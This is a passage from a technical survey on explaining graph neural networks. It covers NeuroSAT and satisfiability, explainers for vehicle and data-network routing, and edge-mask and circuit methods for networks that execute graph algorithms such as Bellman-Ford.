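The construction uses a parity argument. The first formula requires every edge of a graph to be given a direction so that an even number of edges leaves each node. Every edge leaves exactly one node, so the numbers of outgoing edges add up to the number of edges. For a triangle, three even numbers would have to add up to 3, which is impossible. The second formula counts one chosen edge as leaving both of its ends. The total for the triangle is then 4, and the counts 2, 2 and 0 satisfy the formula. The triangle only illustrates the parity argument, and the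 theorem needs larger graphs with a suitable structure.

This construction is also hard to explain with a few clauses. In a connected graph, dropping the requirement at any single node makes the formula satisfiable, because that node can then have the wrong parity. A core must therefore include clauses from every node. An explainer limited to ten clauses could not return a core from a large formula of this kind, even if the network's prediction were correct.

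Peltonen and Wattenhofer consider a related family of formulas, in which every clause has three literals and every literal occurs in three clauses. The ordinary test cannot distinguish any two such formulas with the same number of variables, so a standard GNN can base its prediction only on the formula's size. But if an explainer deletes a clause, some literals occur in only two clauses, and the network can distinguish nodes that it previously treated identically. The change in output would then reflect a pattern that the deletion created, and the explainer could report it as evidence for the original prediction.

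Peltonen and Wattenhofer measured how often the limit matters by taking satisfiable formulas and requiring literals with the same final colour to have the same truth value. If a solver finds the restricted formula unsatisfiable, no GNN with the power of the ordinary test can output a satisfying assignment. Random formulas with three literals per clause almost always remained satisfiable under this restriction after three rounds of the test. Only 234 of 448 formulas from solver competitions did.

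Passing means only that the graph gives the network enough information, not that the network will learn to use it. In G4SATBench, NeuroSAT predicted satisfiability correctly for 84.9% of medium random formulas with three literals per clause. Peltonen and Wattenhofer found almost no obstacle for formulas of that type, so limited expressive power is unlikely to be the main cause of NeuroSAT's mistakes on the satisfiable ones. The theorem also does not cover networks that start from random vectors, which can distinguish otherwise identical literals.

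### The learned procedure as optimisation

If NeuroSAT does search for an assignment, the next step is to describe how. Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024), in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, argue that it behaves like a method for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. Such methods can replace each true-or-false variable with a vector that moves gradually, a technique called continuous relaxation. One version gives each variable a vector $\mathbf{y}$ of length 1 and uses a fixed vector $\mathbf{y}_0$ for "true". It then minimises

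$$\sum_{c}\ \prod_{\ell \in c} \frac{1 - s_\ell\,(\mathbf{y}_\ell \cdot \mathbf{y}_0)}{2}$$

where $c$ runs over the clauses, $\mathbf{y}_\ell$ is the vector of literal $\ell$'s variable, and $s_\ell$ is 1 for a plain literal and −1 for a negated one. The product $\mathbf{y}_\ell \cdot \mathbf{y}_0$ is 1 when the vector points towards "true" and −1 when it points the opposite way. A satisfied clause then costs 0 and a violated clause costs 1.

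For the unsatisfiable formula with the clauses $(x \lor y)$, $(x \lor \neg y)$, $(\neg x \lor z)$ and $(\neg x \lor \neg z)$, let $a$ be the inner product of the vector for $x$ with the "true" vector. The first two clauses together add $(1-a)/2$ to the objective and the last two add $(1+a)/2$, so the total is 1 for any choice of vectors. If the last clause is changed to $(x \lor \neg z)$, the formula is satisfiable, and the objective falls to 0 when the vectors for all three variables point towards "true".

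Hůla and colleagues examined a simplified NeuroSAT that uses vectors of 16 numbers and still reaches 85% accuracy. When they removed its voting layer and classified each formula only by how clearly the literals' vectors separated into two clusters, accuracy was again 85%, so the clusters contain about as much information about the answer as the votes do. True literals from different formulas ended up in the same region of the vector space, and false literals in another. The network therefore seems to have a consistent direction for "true", as the relaxation does.

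In a more direct test, the network was run on several hundred random formulas with two literals per clause, and its vectors were inserted into the objective of a standard relaxation after each round. This objective, which rewards satisfied clauses, rose as the network ran. The optimisation account predicts this rise, but any procedure that satisfies more clauses over time could produce it.

Li and colleagues make a similar comparison with a different algorithm, greedy local search, which changes one variable at a time to reduce the number of violated clauses. They decoded an assignment from the vectors after every round. Early on, many variables changed value and the number of violated clauses fell quickly, and then the assignment settled down. But the networks changed many variables at once, which fits a continuous method better. In both descriptions, the network searches for an assignment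 that violates fewer clauses, and the evidence supports this more strongly than it supports either specific algorithm.

Hůla and colleagues trained a network directly on the formula above. It classified only about 73% of the problems correctly, compared with about 85% after ordinary training, which counts against a close match with the relaxation. Training on single-bit labels may therefore produce something more effective than minimising this particular objective does. They acknowledge that exactly how the messages update the vectors is still unknown.

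Unsatisfiable formulas are a useful check on this account, because a network that reduces violations should find a nearly satisfying assignment even when no satisfying one exists. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, from largely the same research group, reports how often a network that outputs assignments found a nearly satisfying one. The network was trained on formulas with 40 variables and ran for up to 100 rounds on larger ones. The best possible result on these unsatisfiable formulas is one violated clause, because removing the last clause makes them satisfiable.

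| Variables | Satisfiable formulas solved | Unsatisfiable formulas with only one violated clause |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 79.0% | 95.6% |
| 100 | 48.3% | 91.3% |
| 200 | 17.0% | 64.5% |
| 400 | 3.0% | 16.0% |

This network learned from example assignments, so it is unsurprising that its assignments violate few clauses. A network trained only to classify formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable provides stronger evidence, because its training labels did not show which clauses an assignment violated. On unsatisfiable formulas with 40 variables, the assignments decoded from its vectors violated an average of 2.62 clauses, compared with about 21 for random assignments.

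The optimisation account suggests a different way to explain "unsatisfiable", using the clauses that the network's best assignment violates. The formula is satisfiable without these clauses, so every core must contain at least one of them. In the four-clause example, setting all variables to true violates only $(\neg x \lor \neg z)$, so every core must contain that clause. The violated clauses are usually not enough to make the formula unsatisfiable by themselves. A core is enough, although the formula may remain unsatisfiable without it.

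One way to test this explanation is to delete the violated clauses and check whether the network switches to "satisfiable". Finding those clauses requires decoding an assignment from the network's vectors, which is less reliable when the two clusters have not separated. Different random starting vectors can also lead to different assignments, and so to different violated clauses. But the method still gives an answer when NeuroSAT wrongly calls a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Such a formula has no unsatisfiable core, but the violated clauses still show where the search failed.

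## Explaining routing decisions

"Routing" covers two problems. In vehicle routing, a solver chooses the order in which a vehicle visits its customers. In data network routing, a controller chooses the links that carry traffic from one switch to another. Edge masks fit data network routing fairly well, but most work on vehicle routing uses other methods to explain decisions.

### How a solver picks the next customer

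Many neural solvers build a route one customer at a time. At each step, the network scores each place and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities, as Zhang, Cao and colleagues describe in *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models* (2025).

Before the softmax, a fixed rule removes the places that the vehicle may not visit next. These always include the places it has already visited. In many solvers they also include customers whose demand exceeds the remaining capacity or whose time window has closed. If $F_t$ is the set of places left at step $t$ and $u_{t,a}$ is the score of place $a$, the probability of choosing $a$ is

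$$p_t(a) = \frac{\exp(u_{t,a})}{\sum_{b \in F_t} \exp(u_{t,b})}$$

This feasibility mask is part of the solver and has nothing to do with an explainer's edge mask.

Suppose a van has room for three more parcels, and customers A, B and C are expecting 2, 5 and 1. The network gives them scores of 1, 2 and 0.5. Without the mask, B would have a probability of 0.63. The mask removes B because five parcels don't fit, regardless of the network's scores. This leaves A with 0.62 and C with 0.38, and the van goes to A because its score is higher than C's.

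*Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (2026) describes another kind of solver, in which a network produces a heatmap that gives every edge a probability of belonging to the best route. A separate search then builds the route. GNNExplainer or PGExplainer could explain one edge's probability, since the network computes it for a fixed graph. But the explanation would not cover the search, which may leave a high-probability edge out of the route.

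### Why a subgraph is an awkward answer

Someone could also hold the partial route fixed and run GNNExplainer on a single step, treating the next customer as the predicted class. The result would be hard to interpret because the graph is complete. Masking the edge between two customers blocks a message in the GNN, but the vehicle can still drive between them, and their coordinates still determine the distance. The explanation subgraph therefore looks like part of a road map, but its edges represent messages rather than roads.

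Deleting nodes causes a different problem. If an explainer keeps only the vehicle's current position and the chosen customer, the solver has one option left and picks it with probability 1. That subgraph is always sufficient, but it doesn't explain the choice. SubgraphX avoids this by setting the features of excluded nodes to zero instead of deleting them, but this moves the other customers to a corner of the map.

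In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) objects that GNNExplainer explains a single run of a network on a static graph, whereas a routing solver's state changes with every decision. A route through 100 places would need about 100 explanations, and none of them would show how an early choice affected later ones.

People also tend to ask contrastive questions, such as "why this customer and not that one?" Explaining the chosen customer's score may not answer them. Suppose customers A and C have scores $3c - d_A$ and $3c - d_C$, where $c$ is the van's remaining capacity and $d$ is the distance to the customer. Capacity has the largest effect on A's score, but it raises C's score by the same amount. The scores differ by $d_C - d_A$, so the van goes to A because A is closer. Running GNNExplainer once for each customer would produce two subgraphs, and someone would still have to work out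 how they differ.

### RouteExplainer's comparison of two routes

Kikuta and colleagues answer the contrastive question by solving the rest of the route again with the alternative edge forced in. To measure the effect of an edge, RouteExplainer treats the route as a chain of causes. Each edge adds to a running total, such as the travel time, and every later total depends on it:

$$S_{t+1} = S_t + d(\pi_t, \pi_{t+1})$$

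Here $\pi_t$ is the place visited at step $t$ and $d$ is the travel time between two places. The influence of an edge is the list of all later totals, together with a label for each later edge. For routes with time windows, RouteExplainer reduces this list to four numbers:

- the total on arrival at the next place
- the total at the end of the route
- the share of later edges that the route uses because they are short
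- the share of the remaining places that the route still reaches

The explanation consists of the differences between the two routes on these numbers, which the language model GPT-4 turns into text.

For example, a vehicle has reached A at time 3 and still has to visit B and D before returning to the depot. The travel times are 1 for A–B, 2 for A–D, 2 for B–D, 3 from B to the depot and 2 from D to the depot. D closes at time 5. The actual route reaches D at 5, B at 7 and the depot at 10. A dispatcher might ask why the vehicle did not go to B first. It would then reach B at 4 but could not reach D until 6, so it would have to skip D and would return to the depot at 7. This alternative finishes three time units earlier but serves only one of the two remaining customers.

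Kikuta and colleagues call the edge labels "intentions". To label an edge, they fix the route up to that point and solve the rest again without the time windows. If the solver picks the same edge, the label is "route length", and otherwise it is "time window". In the example, going to B first would take 5 units without time windows and going to D first would take 7, so the actual edge A–D is labeled "time window". Despite the name, the label describes the problem and not the solver's internal computation.

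Labelling edges this way requires many solver runs, so Kikuta and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the labels. The classifier is a transformer that processes the edges in order, trained on 128,000 instances of each problem. The table shows the macro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results. The first two columns give the best of three versions of the classifier. The last two give the scores for labels produced with OR-Tools, a standard solver, instead of LKH, the solver used for the reference labels.

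| Problem | Classifier, 20 places | Classifier, 50 places | OR-Tools, 20 places | OR-Tools, 50 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time windows | 94.5 | 93.1 | 96.5 | 94.3 |
| Prizes for visits | 90.2 | 84.8 | 93.5 | 84.9 |
| Vehicle capacity | 91.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 | 89.1 |
| Prizes and time windows | 78.7 | 69.2 | reference | reference |

With 50 places, the classifier matched the LKH labels almost as well as OR-Tools did. The labels depend on the solver, so some of the classifier's apparent errors may come from cases with no clear answer. The last problem has three classes instead of two, which partly explains its lower scores. Scores on alternative routes were at most about two points lower.

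The classifier labelled 10,000 routes in one to three seconds. The solvers took 2 to 12 minutes for routes with 50 places, but OR-Tools needed only 14 to 25 seconds for routes with 20. Even at 12 minutes, a solver takes less than a tenth of a second per route, and RouteExplainer has to run a solver for the alternative route anyway. The classifier's speed therefore matters more to a service with thousands of users than to a single dispatcher.

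There is much less evidence about the explanations themselves. Kikuta and colleagues present one case, in which a tourist in Kyoto asks why their route goes from Fushimi Inari Shrine to Ginkaku-ji and not to Kiyomizu-dera. According to the generated text, the alternative would make the tourist miss the Kyoto Geishinkan, where they had planned a guided tour and lunch. The researchers judged this text themselves and did not test whether explanations help tourists or dispatchers make better decisions.

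The comparison can also mislead if the actual route comes from a weak solver. Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, tested POMO, a neural solver trained on 100 places. On 500 evenly scattered places, its tours were 34% longer than those of a classical solver. If RouteExplainer used a strong solver for the alternative route, that route could come out ahead because of its later choices rather than the disputed edge. Re-solving the rest of the actual route with the same strong solver would make the comparison fair.

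RouteExplainer is not a subgraph explainer. It replaces the explanation subgraph with a second route and a list of differences.

### Attributing a choice to the inputs

Afifi studies the network itself, using solvers that handle vehicle capacity, time windows, distance limits, collections as well as deliveries, and routes that need not return to the depot. Each instance has 50 customers. Afifi compares three encoders, which turn the instance into vectors: a plain attention network, a GNN called UniMP, and UniMP with a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends different inputs through different sub-networks.

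Each encoder works with two kinds of decoder, which pick the next customer. The hard-mask decoder removes every infeasible customer before the softmax. The recourse decoder removes only customers the vehicle has already visited. During training it can pick an infeasible customer but incurs a penalty, so it has to learn the constraints. Its routes are on average 2.8–2.9% longer than the best known routes, compared with 1.4–1.8% for the hard-mask decoder.

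#### Probing the encoder

A probe is a simple model that predicts a property of the instance from a network's vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors contain the information, although the network may not use it. Afifi reports that probes detected open routes with F1 scores of 0.99–1.00 from the two GNN encoders' vectors and about 0.5 from the attention encoder's. For predicting whether two customers belong on the same route, all the encoders' vectors worked about equally well.

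The low F1 score for open routes is puzzling because Afifi also found that the main direction of variation in the attention encoder's vectors had a correlation of −1.00 with whether the route is open. A linear probe could make this prediction from that direction alone, so the low score may reflect the scoring procedure rather than missing information.

#### Three attribution methods

To explain the decoder's choices, Afifi applies three methods that give each input a number for its contribution:

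- The gradient is the slope of the chosen customer's score with respect to the input.
- Integrated gradients averages that slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies it by the change in the input.
- DeepLIFT compares the activations inside the network with those for a reference input and passes the differences back to the inputs.

Gradients and integrated gradients can disagree even on a tiny example. Suppose a customer's score is $\min(c, 1)$, where $c$ is the remaining capacity. If $c$ is 3, a small change in capacity has no effect on the score, so the gradient is 0. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of 0, averages the slope from 0 to 3. The slope is 1 over the first third of that range and 0 over the rest, so the average is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives a contribution of 1.

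The same disagreement appeared in the experiments. For the attention encoder, the gradient method assigned about 60% of the total attribution to capacity and demand, while integrated gradients assigned over 40% to time windows. Afifi then tested the attributions by perturbing the customer with the highest attribution. With the gradient method, this changed the solver's choice in 46–52% of steps, and the average for the other methods was within two percentage points. Perturbing the top five customers changed the choice in only 47–56% of steps.

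The methods differ on which of a customer's features matter, but the test perturbs whole customers, so it could not have settled the disagreement. Changing only the demands, or only the time windows, would be a more suitable test.

For contrastive questions, Afifi attributes the margin between the chosen customer $a$ and the best alternative $a'$:

$$\Delta_t = u_{t,a} - u_{t,a'}$$

An input that raises both scores equally gets no credit, as with capacity in the earlier example. The margin averages about 2, which Afifi interprets as many close decisions, but under a plain softmax a margin of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1. Afifi also reports an average log-probability gap of 8.5 to 9.9, or odds of thousands to one. By either figure, the chosen customer usually has a clear lead.

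#### Sanity and stability checks

An attribution method can highlight inputs because of the network's architecture, regardless of what the network has learned. Afifi checked for this by repeating the perturbation test on copies of the networks with random weights.

| Encoder | Choices changed, trained | Choices changed, random weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.47 | 0.27 | about 1.7 |
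| UniMP | 0.49 | 0.12 | about 4.2 |
| UniMP with mixture of experts | 0.47 | 0.14 | about 3.5 |

A ratio near 1 would mean that training had made no difference. Afifi concludes that part of the attention encoder's attribution comes from its architecture. But the trained networks all scored about the same, so the ratios differ because the untrained networks' scores differ. The attention encoder's low ratio may mostly show that an untrained attention network changes its choice easily. Perturbing a randomly chosen customer in the trained network would test more directly whether the attributions identify the customers that matter.

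Afifi also compared four separately trained copies of each solver. The copies agreed on the most important customer only about half the time. This disagreement makes an explanation hard to reuse after retraining, but the explanation could still be correct, because networks with different weights may rely on different customers.

### Changes that would make a customer feasible

A dispatcher might also ask what would have to change for the vehicle to visit a different customer. Afifi searches seven possible changes, including a later closing time, a smaller demand and a larger vehicle. The search divides the margin by its slope with respect to each input to estimate how much that input must change to bring the margin to zero. If the margin is 2 and each extra unit of capacity reduces it by 0.5, the estimate is 4 units. The search then applies the three smallest changes one at a time and reruns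 the step.

A change can succeed by switching the solver's choice or by making an infeasible alternative feasible. The search found at least one success in 32–49% of steps, and almost all the successes were switches. It made an alternative feasible in 3–6% of steps with recourse decoders and in none with hard-mask decoders.

The rate is zero because a hard mask removes infeasible customers before the search can consider them. To separate the effect of the mask from that of training, Afifi widened the search on the hard-mask networks to include all unvisited customers. The rate stayed at 0.00 for all three encoders. Afifi's explanation is that these networks never learned to give infeasible customers meaningful scores, so the best alternative was almost always feasible and there was nothing to repair.

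This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Training under a hard mask doesn't reward the network for raising or lowering an infeasible customer's score, so some infeasible customers could score high by accident. Counting how often an infeasible customer ranks second would test the explanation directly.

The result also concerns only the alternatives that the network ranks highly. A dispatcher who names a customer can use the instance alone to find a change that makes that customer feasible. In the van example, two more units of capacity would do this for customer B. The dispatcher would need to run the solver to find out whether it would then choose that customer.

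Afifi's method returns a ranking of inputs and, when the search succeeds, a small change to the instance. Like RouteExplainer, it does not return subgraphs.

### Routes that the solver anticipates

A solver may choose a move partly because of moves it has not made yet. Zhang and colleagues used probes to test whether three solvers encode when the nearest customer is the wrong choice. The solvers were POMO, the attention model of Kool and colleagues, and LEHD, whose decoder has more layers than its encoder. Probes on the final vectors distinguished the optimal edge from the edge to the nearest customer with an AUC of 0.83–0.86, where 0.5 is chance. Probes on the initial vectors scored about 0.5, so the networks had computed something beyond distance.

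Askari and colleagues tested whether such information affects the choice. They first trained probes to predict which customer the solver itself would visit several steps later. For LEHD, the probes correctly predicted the customer two steps ahead about 80% of the time. For the other two solvers, accuracy fell sharply after the first step.

They then intervened on LEHD by taking its two most probable next customers at a given step and having it build the route that begins with the second. They shifted the vectors of the customers visited two to five steps ahead on that route in the direction that the probes associate with a future visit, leaving the vectors of the two competing customers unchanged. This narrowed the gap between the two competing customers' scores in favour of the second, while shifts in random directions had little effect. LEHD's choice of the next customer therefore appears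 to depend partly on which customers it would visit afterwards. An explanation subgraph might contain those later customers, but it would not show that they matter as a continuation of the route.

For POMO, the main reason for a choice may be even harder to express as a subgraph. Askari and colleagues found that POMO tends to move clockwise around its starting place, while the attention model moves anticlockwise. When they replaced the starting place's vector with that of another place, POMO's later route kept about 96% of its order, while LEHD often reversed direction if the new place lay on the opposite side. If POMO picks a customer because it comes next in a clockwise sweep, the explanation is a rule about all the positions, which no small set of places can represent.

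Another approach looks for recognisable components in the solver's vectors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that split a vector into many components, with only a few active at once. Askari and colleagues report that some of these components correspond to boundaries and clusters of places, but note that they did not test whether the components cause the solver's choices.

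### Edge masks for data networks

Subgraph explanations suit data networks better, because the connections carry information that coordinates do not. RouteNet, a well-studied example, is a GNN that predicts the delay on each path through a network from the network's layout, traffic and current routing. Its input graph has one node per link and one per path, with an edge wherever a path uses a link. Masking an edge has a clear meaning because it reduces the interaction between one path and one link.

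*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Metis, which learns a mask over these link–path pairs. Its loss has the same three parts as GNNExplainer's, but when the output is a number, the first part is the squared difference between the original output and the output under the mask. This avoids the need for a tolerance that defines when a predicted delay counts as unchanged. It also penalises errors in both directions, so the mask has to keep connections that lower the delay as well as those that raise it.

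Meng and colleagues applied Metis to a version of RouteNet that uses predicted delays to choose paths. On a 14-switch network, the highest mask weight, 0.886, went to the first link of a path from switch 6 to switch 9. The other candidate paths began with a different link and were longer. Another high weight, 0.878, went to a link that let traffic avoid a congested one. The mask gives only each path-link pair and its weight, and the researchers supplied the reasons for the high weights by examining the map.

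The first of two checks adds up the mask weights on each link and compares the total with the link's traffic, which gives a correlation of 0.81. This is weak evidence, because a busy link usually belongs to many paths and so has more weights to add up. Even a mask with the same weight everywhere would probably correlate with traffic.

The second check is more useful. Suppose an operator has to move traffic off a path and can leave it at either of two switches. A low mask weight on the next link suggests the original choice there was not critical, so leaving at that point should add less delay. Meng and colleagues compared the difference in weights with the difference in measured delay for 750 such cases. The two differences agreed in direction in 72% of them, and another 19% were near misses. The masks therefore help predict how a change will affect delay, though the study does not compare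 them with a simple rule such as taking the shorter detour.

### NetXplain and its learned masks

Metis took 80 seconds on average to produce a mask, because it runs a new optimisation for every input. In *NetXplain*, Pujol-Perich, Suárez-Varela and colleagues (2021) trained a second GNN to predict the masks directly. They explained RouteNet in its original role of predicting delays, so their explanations don't cover how paths are chosen.

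RouteNet was trained on 300,000 simulated cases, and Metis was run on a random sample of about 5% of them to obtain target masks. NetXplain has the same architecture as RouteNet and starts from its trained weights, except in the final step, where it joins the vectors of a link and a path and computes the mask weight for that pair. Training adjusts NetXplain until its masks resemble those from Metis.

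The table shows the average relative difference between NetXplain's masks and those from Metis, and the time each method took per mask. For the first two networks, NetXplain had trained on other traffic and routings from the same network. It had never trained on GBN.

| Network | Switches | Relative error | Metis | NetXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFNet | 14 | 2.4% | 98 s | 0.012 s |
| GEANT2 | 24 | 4.5% | 191 s | 0.029 s |
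| GBN | 17 | 11% | 151 s | 0.021 s |

NetXplain is thousands of times faster once trained, but computing 15,000 target masks at 98 seconds each takes about 17 days on one machine. NetXplain therefore saves time only if someone needs many thousands of explanations, for instance to test a product on a wide range of networks before releasing it.

NetXplain resembles PGExplainer, whose shared network also scores each edge from the vectors at its two ends. Pujol-Perich and colleagues discuss GNNExplainer and Metis as earlier work but not PGExplainer, which had appeared the year before. The main difference is that PGExplainer runs the original GNN on masked graphs and is trained to preserve its output, while NetXplain is trained to copy another explainer, without checking what RouteNet predicts under the new masks. PGExplainer also uses the original GNN's vectors as they are, while NetXplain computes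 its own with weights that training can change.

An advantage of copying is that the teacher can be any method that produces masks, even one as slow as SubgraphX. But NetXplain also copies the teacher's mistakes. If Metis gave a high weight to a connection that RouteNet ignored, NetXplain would score better by also giving it a high weight.

Of the methods described here, only Metis and NetXplain explain routing with subgraphs in the strict sense, because a cut-off turns their weights into a set of edges. That set may change even when the average error is small. The five highest weights that Meng and colleagues list lie between 0.874 and 0.886, a range of about 1.4%. Errors of 2.4% could change their order, and errors of 11% could replace some of them with other connections. Running RouteNet on NetXplain's masks and comparing the predicted delays would show whether such changes matter.

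## Explaining networks that execute graph algorithms or find cliques

With a minimum aggregator, as in the row A–B–C, lowering an edge's weight can give its message more influence, which is a problem when explaining networks that imitate Bellman-Ford.

### Edge masks under a minimum

Suppose a node has no distance yet and has two neighbours, $a$ and $b$. Neighbour $a$ is at distance 2 from the source, and its edge to the node has length 3. Neighbour $b$ is at distance 1, and its edge has length 6. Bellman-Ford gives the node the distance

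$$\min(2 + 3,\ 1 + 6) = \min(5, 7) = 5$$

The answer comes from $a$. The edge from $b$ could have any length of 4 or more without changing it.

An explainer that scales the two messages by $\omega_a$ and $\omega_b$ computes $\min(5\omega_a, 7\omega_b)$. The answer stays at 5 only if $\omega_a = 1$ and $\omega_b \geq 5/7$ (about 0.71). If $\omega_b$ drops to 0.5, the message from $b$ falls to 3.5 and becomes the minimum, so the mask has to keep the irrelevant edge. The size penalty can lower $\omega_b$ only to about 5/7, and the entropy penalty pushes any weight above 0.5 towards 1.

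In this example $a$ still ranks first, so keeping only the top edge gives the right explanation, but a cut-off of 0.5 keeps both edges. The weight of an irrelevant edge depends on how close its message was to the selected message. A neighbour with a message of 50 would need a weight of only 0.1.

If the network predicts the node's predecessor instead of its distance, the ranking can reverse. Suppose it applies a softmax to the negated messages, so that the smallest message gets the highest probability. On the full graph, $a$ has a probability of 0.88. The correct mask, $(\omega_a, \omega_b) = (1, 0)$, gives messages of 5 and 0, which lowers the probability of $a$ to 0.007. The opposite mask, $(0, 1)$, gives messages of 0 and 7 and raises it to 0.999. Both masks have the same size, so GNNExplainer's loss is much lower for the one that discards $a$ and keeps $b$.

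These calculations assume that the mask scales messages, but the published rules for GNNExplainer and PGExplainer do not specify how a fractional edge should enter a minimum. Ying and colleagues multiply the table of edges by the mask and offer GNNExplainer for any network with message, aggregation and update steps, which includes networks that take a minimum. Luo and colleagues describe PGExplainer as applicable to all kinds of GNNs. *Illuminati* (2023), which presents an explainer for cybersecurity networks, states the usual reading, that edge masks learn how much of each message to pass on. *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a PGExplainer weight of zero as masking out the edge. The two descriptions agree for a sum, where a message of zero changes nothing, but not for a minimum, where a message of zero would be chosen over any positive one.

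SubgraphX sets the features of excluded nodes to zero, which causes a different problem. If it sets the distance of $a$ to 0, the message from $a$ becomes $0 + 3 = 3$, and the node's distance falls from 5 to 3. Since a distance of 0 marks the source, the explainer has in effect added a second source. The table compares four ways of removing a neighbour.

| Removal rule | Distance without $a$ | Distance without $b$ |
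|---|---|---|
| Scale the message to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the neighbour's distance to 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Delete the edge | 7 | 5 |
| Replace the message with 1,000 | 7 | 5 |

Only the last two rules give the results that Bellman-Ford would give. Without $a$, the shortest route goes through $b$ and has length 7.

Zero-filling gets the direction of the effect wrong here, but it still identifies $a$ as the neighbour that matters. In other cases it can pick the wrong neighbour. If we replace $b$ with a neighbour $c$ at distance 9 whose edge has length 1, the messages are 5 from $a$ and 10 from $c$, so $a$ still determines the answer. With zero-filling, the distance is 1 when both neighbours are absent, 1 when only $a$ is present, 3 when only $c$ is present and 5 when both are present. The Shapley values are therefore 1 for $a$ and 3 for $c$, which gives the irrelevant neighbour $c$ three times as much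 credit as $a$.

### Removal rules that suit a minimum

A removed message should take a value that can't affect the aggregator's output. That value is 0 for a sum and infinity for a minimum, though in practice any number larger than all real distances works for a minimum.

Deleting the edge has the same effect, but an edge is either deleted or kept, so gradient descent has no gradient to use. *Illuminati* comes closer to deletion by using the hard concrete distribution, which stretches random weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clips them to that range, so that many are exactly 0 or 1. A developer could then remove the edges with weight 0 from the graph. Edges with weights between 0 and 1 would still have their messages scaled, so the original problem would remain for those edges.

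Another option is to mix the message $m$ with a large number, as in $\omega m + (1-\omega) \times 1000$. GNNExplainer's feature mask (Ying et al.) has the same form, but mixes each feature with a value sampled from the data. In the example, $\omega_b$ can now fall to 0 without changing the answer. However, the message changes very steeply with the weight. Lowering $\omega_a$ from 1 to 0.998 raises the message from $a$ to 6.99, almost enough to make the message from $b$ the minimum. The rule $m - \log \omega$ is gentler. It leaves the message unchanged at a weight of 1, adds 0.69 at a weight of 0.5 and goes to infinity as the weight approaches 0.

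Another method is to record which neighbour supplied the minimum, without removing anything. *Pointer Graph Networks* (2020) uses this idea for a network whose last step takes a maximum over all nodes. Each number in the final vector comes from a single node, so the researchers could count how often the relevant nodes supplied one. In a trained Bellman-Ford network, different numbers in a node's vector may come from different neighbours, so this method would give a count for each neighbour rather than a single winner. The counts would also not show what happens when the winner is removed.

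### An early test on breadth-first search

In 2019, Veličković and colleagues applied a version of GNNExplainer to one of their algorithmic networks, which used a maximum aggregator and predicted which nodes a source can reach. For a given node, the explainer learned a mask over the edges to its neighbours, using the reachability loss and a size penalty. They took the edge with the highest weight as the explanation and compared it with the node's true predecessor in breadth-first search. They then moved to the true predecessor and repeated the procedure until they reached the source.

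The explainer picked the true predecessor in 93.85% of cases, and 82.16% of the paths contained no errors. If errors were independent, a three-edge path would contain none about 83% of the time, so the two figures are consistent.

Scaling messages works better for this task than for shortest paths. If reachable neighbours send 1 and the others send 0, a weight of 0 removes a message from the maximum without side effects. But the learned messages are vectors that may contain negative numbers, and scaling a negative number towards zero makes it more likely to be the maximum.

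The comparison has no baseline, which matters because some of the graphs were trees and ladders, where a node has few neighbours and a random choice would often be right. It also measures agreement with the algorithm rather than with the network. Veličković and colleagues note that a mismatch could come from either a wrong prediction or a wrong explanation. A match could also be misleading if the network reached its answer another way.

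### MINAR's search for circuits

*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) explains algorithmic networks by looking for circuits inside them. These circuits are made of connections between neurons, so a MINAR explanation is part of the network rather than a subgraph of the input.

The direct way to test a connection is to remove it and measure how much the output changes. This takes one run of the network for every connection, and even their small networks have over 18,000. MINAR uses a faster approximation called attribution patching, which comes from research on language models. It runs the network on a normal input and on a corrupted one, then scores the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ as

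$$(z_i' - z_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \psi_j}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the outputs of neuron $i$ on the normal and corrupted inputs, $\psi_j$ is neuron $j$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the network's two final outputs. If neuron $i$ outputs 3 on the normal input and 0 on the corrupted one, and the slope is −0.2, the score is 0.6. Scoring every connection takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A slower version averages the slope over several steps between the two inputs (20 in most of the experiments).

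The scoring has to be adapted for a GNN because a GNN applies the same neurons at every node. On a graph with 100 nodes, each neuron has 100 outputs, so each connection has 100 scores. MINAR averages these over the nodes and then over many graphs before taking the absolute value. A connection that scores 0.4 at half the nodes and −0.4 at the other half therefore scores 0 overall, however important it is. He and colleagues note that the node scores could be combined in other ways.

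The corrupted graph has the same nodes and edges as the original, so the outputs can be compared node by node. For shortest paths, the corruption sets all edge lengths to 0 and swaps the starting values, giving the source 1,000 and every other node 0.

MINAR then builds the circuit by taking the highest-scoring connection and adding the highest-scoring path from input to output that contains it. It repeats this step with the next connection not yet in the circuit. Every circuit can therefore run as a small network, which keeping only the highest-scoring connections would not guarantee.

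### The Bellman-Ford circuit

The first experiment used a network for which theory predicts the right answer. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network with a minimum aggregator must implement Bellman-Ford if it performs almost perfectly on a small, carefully chosen training set. For larger networks, the result also requires a penalty on the size of the weights.

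As a simplified case, suppose the network computes each message as $p \times \text{distance} + q \times \text{length}$. A training example with distance 0, length 1 and answer 1 forces $q = 1$, and another with distance 1, length 0 and answer 1 forces $p = 1$. The network then adds distance and length correctly on graphs of any size.

He and colleagues trained a two-round network in this way on a few graphs with up to 6 nodes and tested it on 300 graphs with up to 200 nodes. MINAR found a circuit that uses 10 of the network's 18,240 connections, the minimum the theory predicts. Each round needs two connections to add the distance and the edge length, and three to carry the sum through the rest of the round.

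| Network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Full network | 0.0578 |
| Circuit alone | 0.0545 |
| Full network without the circuit | 21,870.68 |

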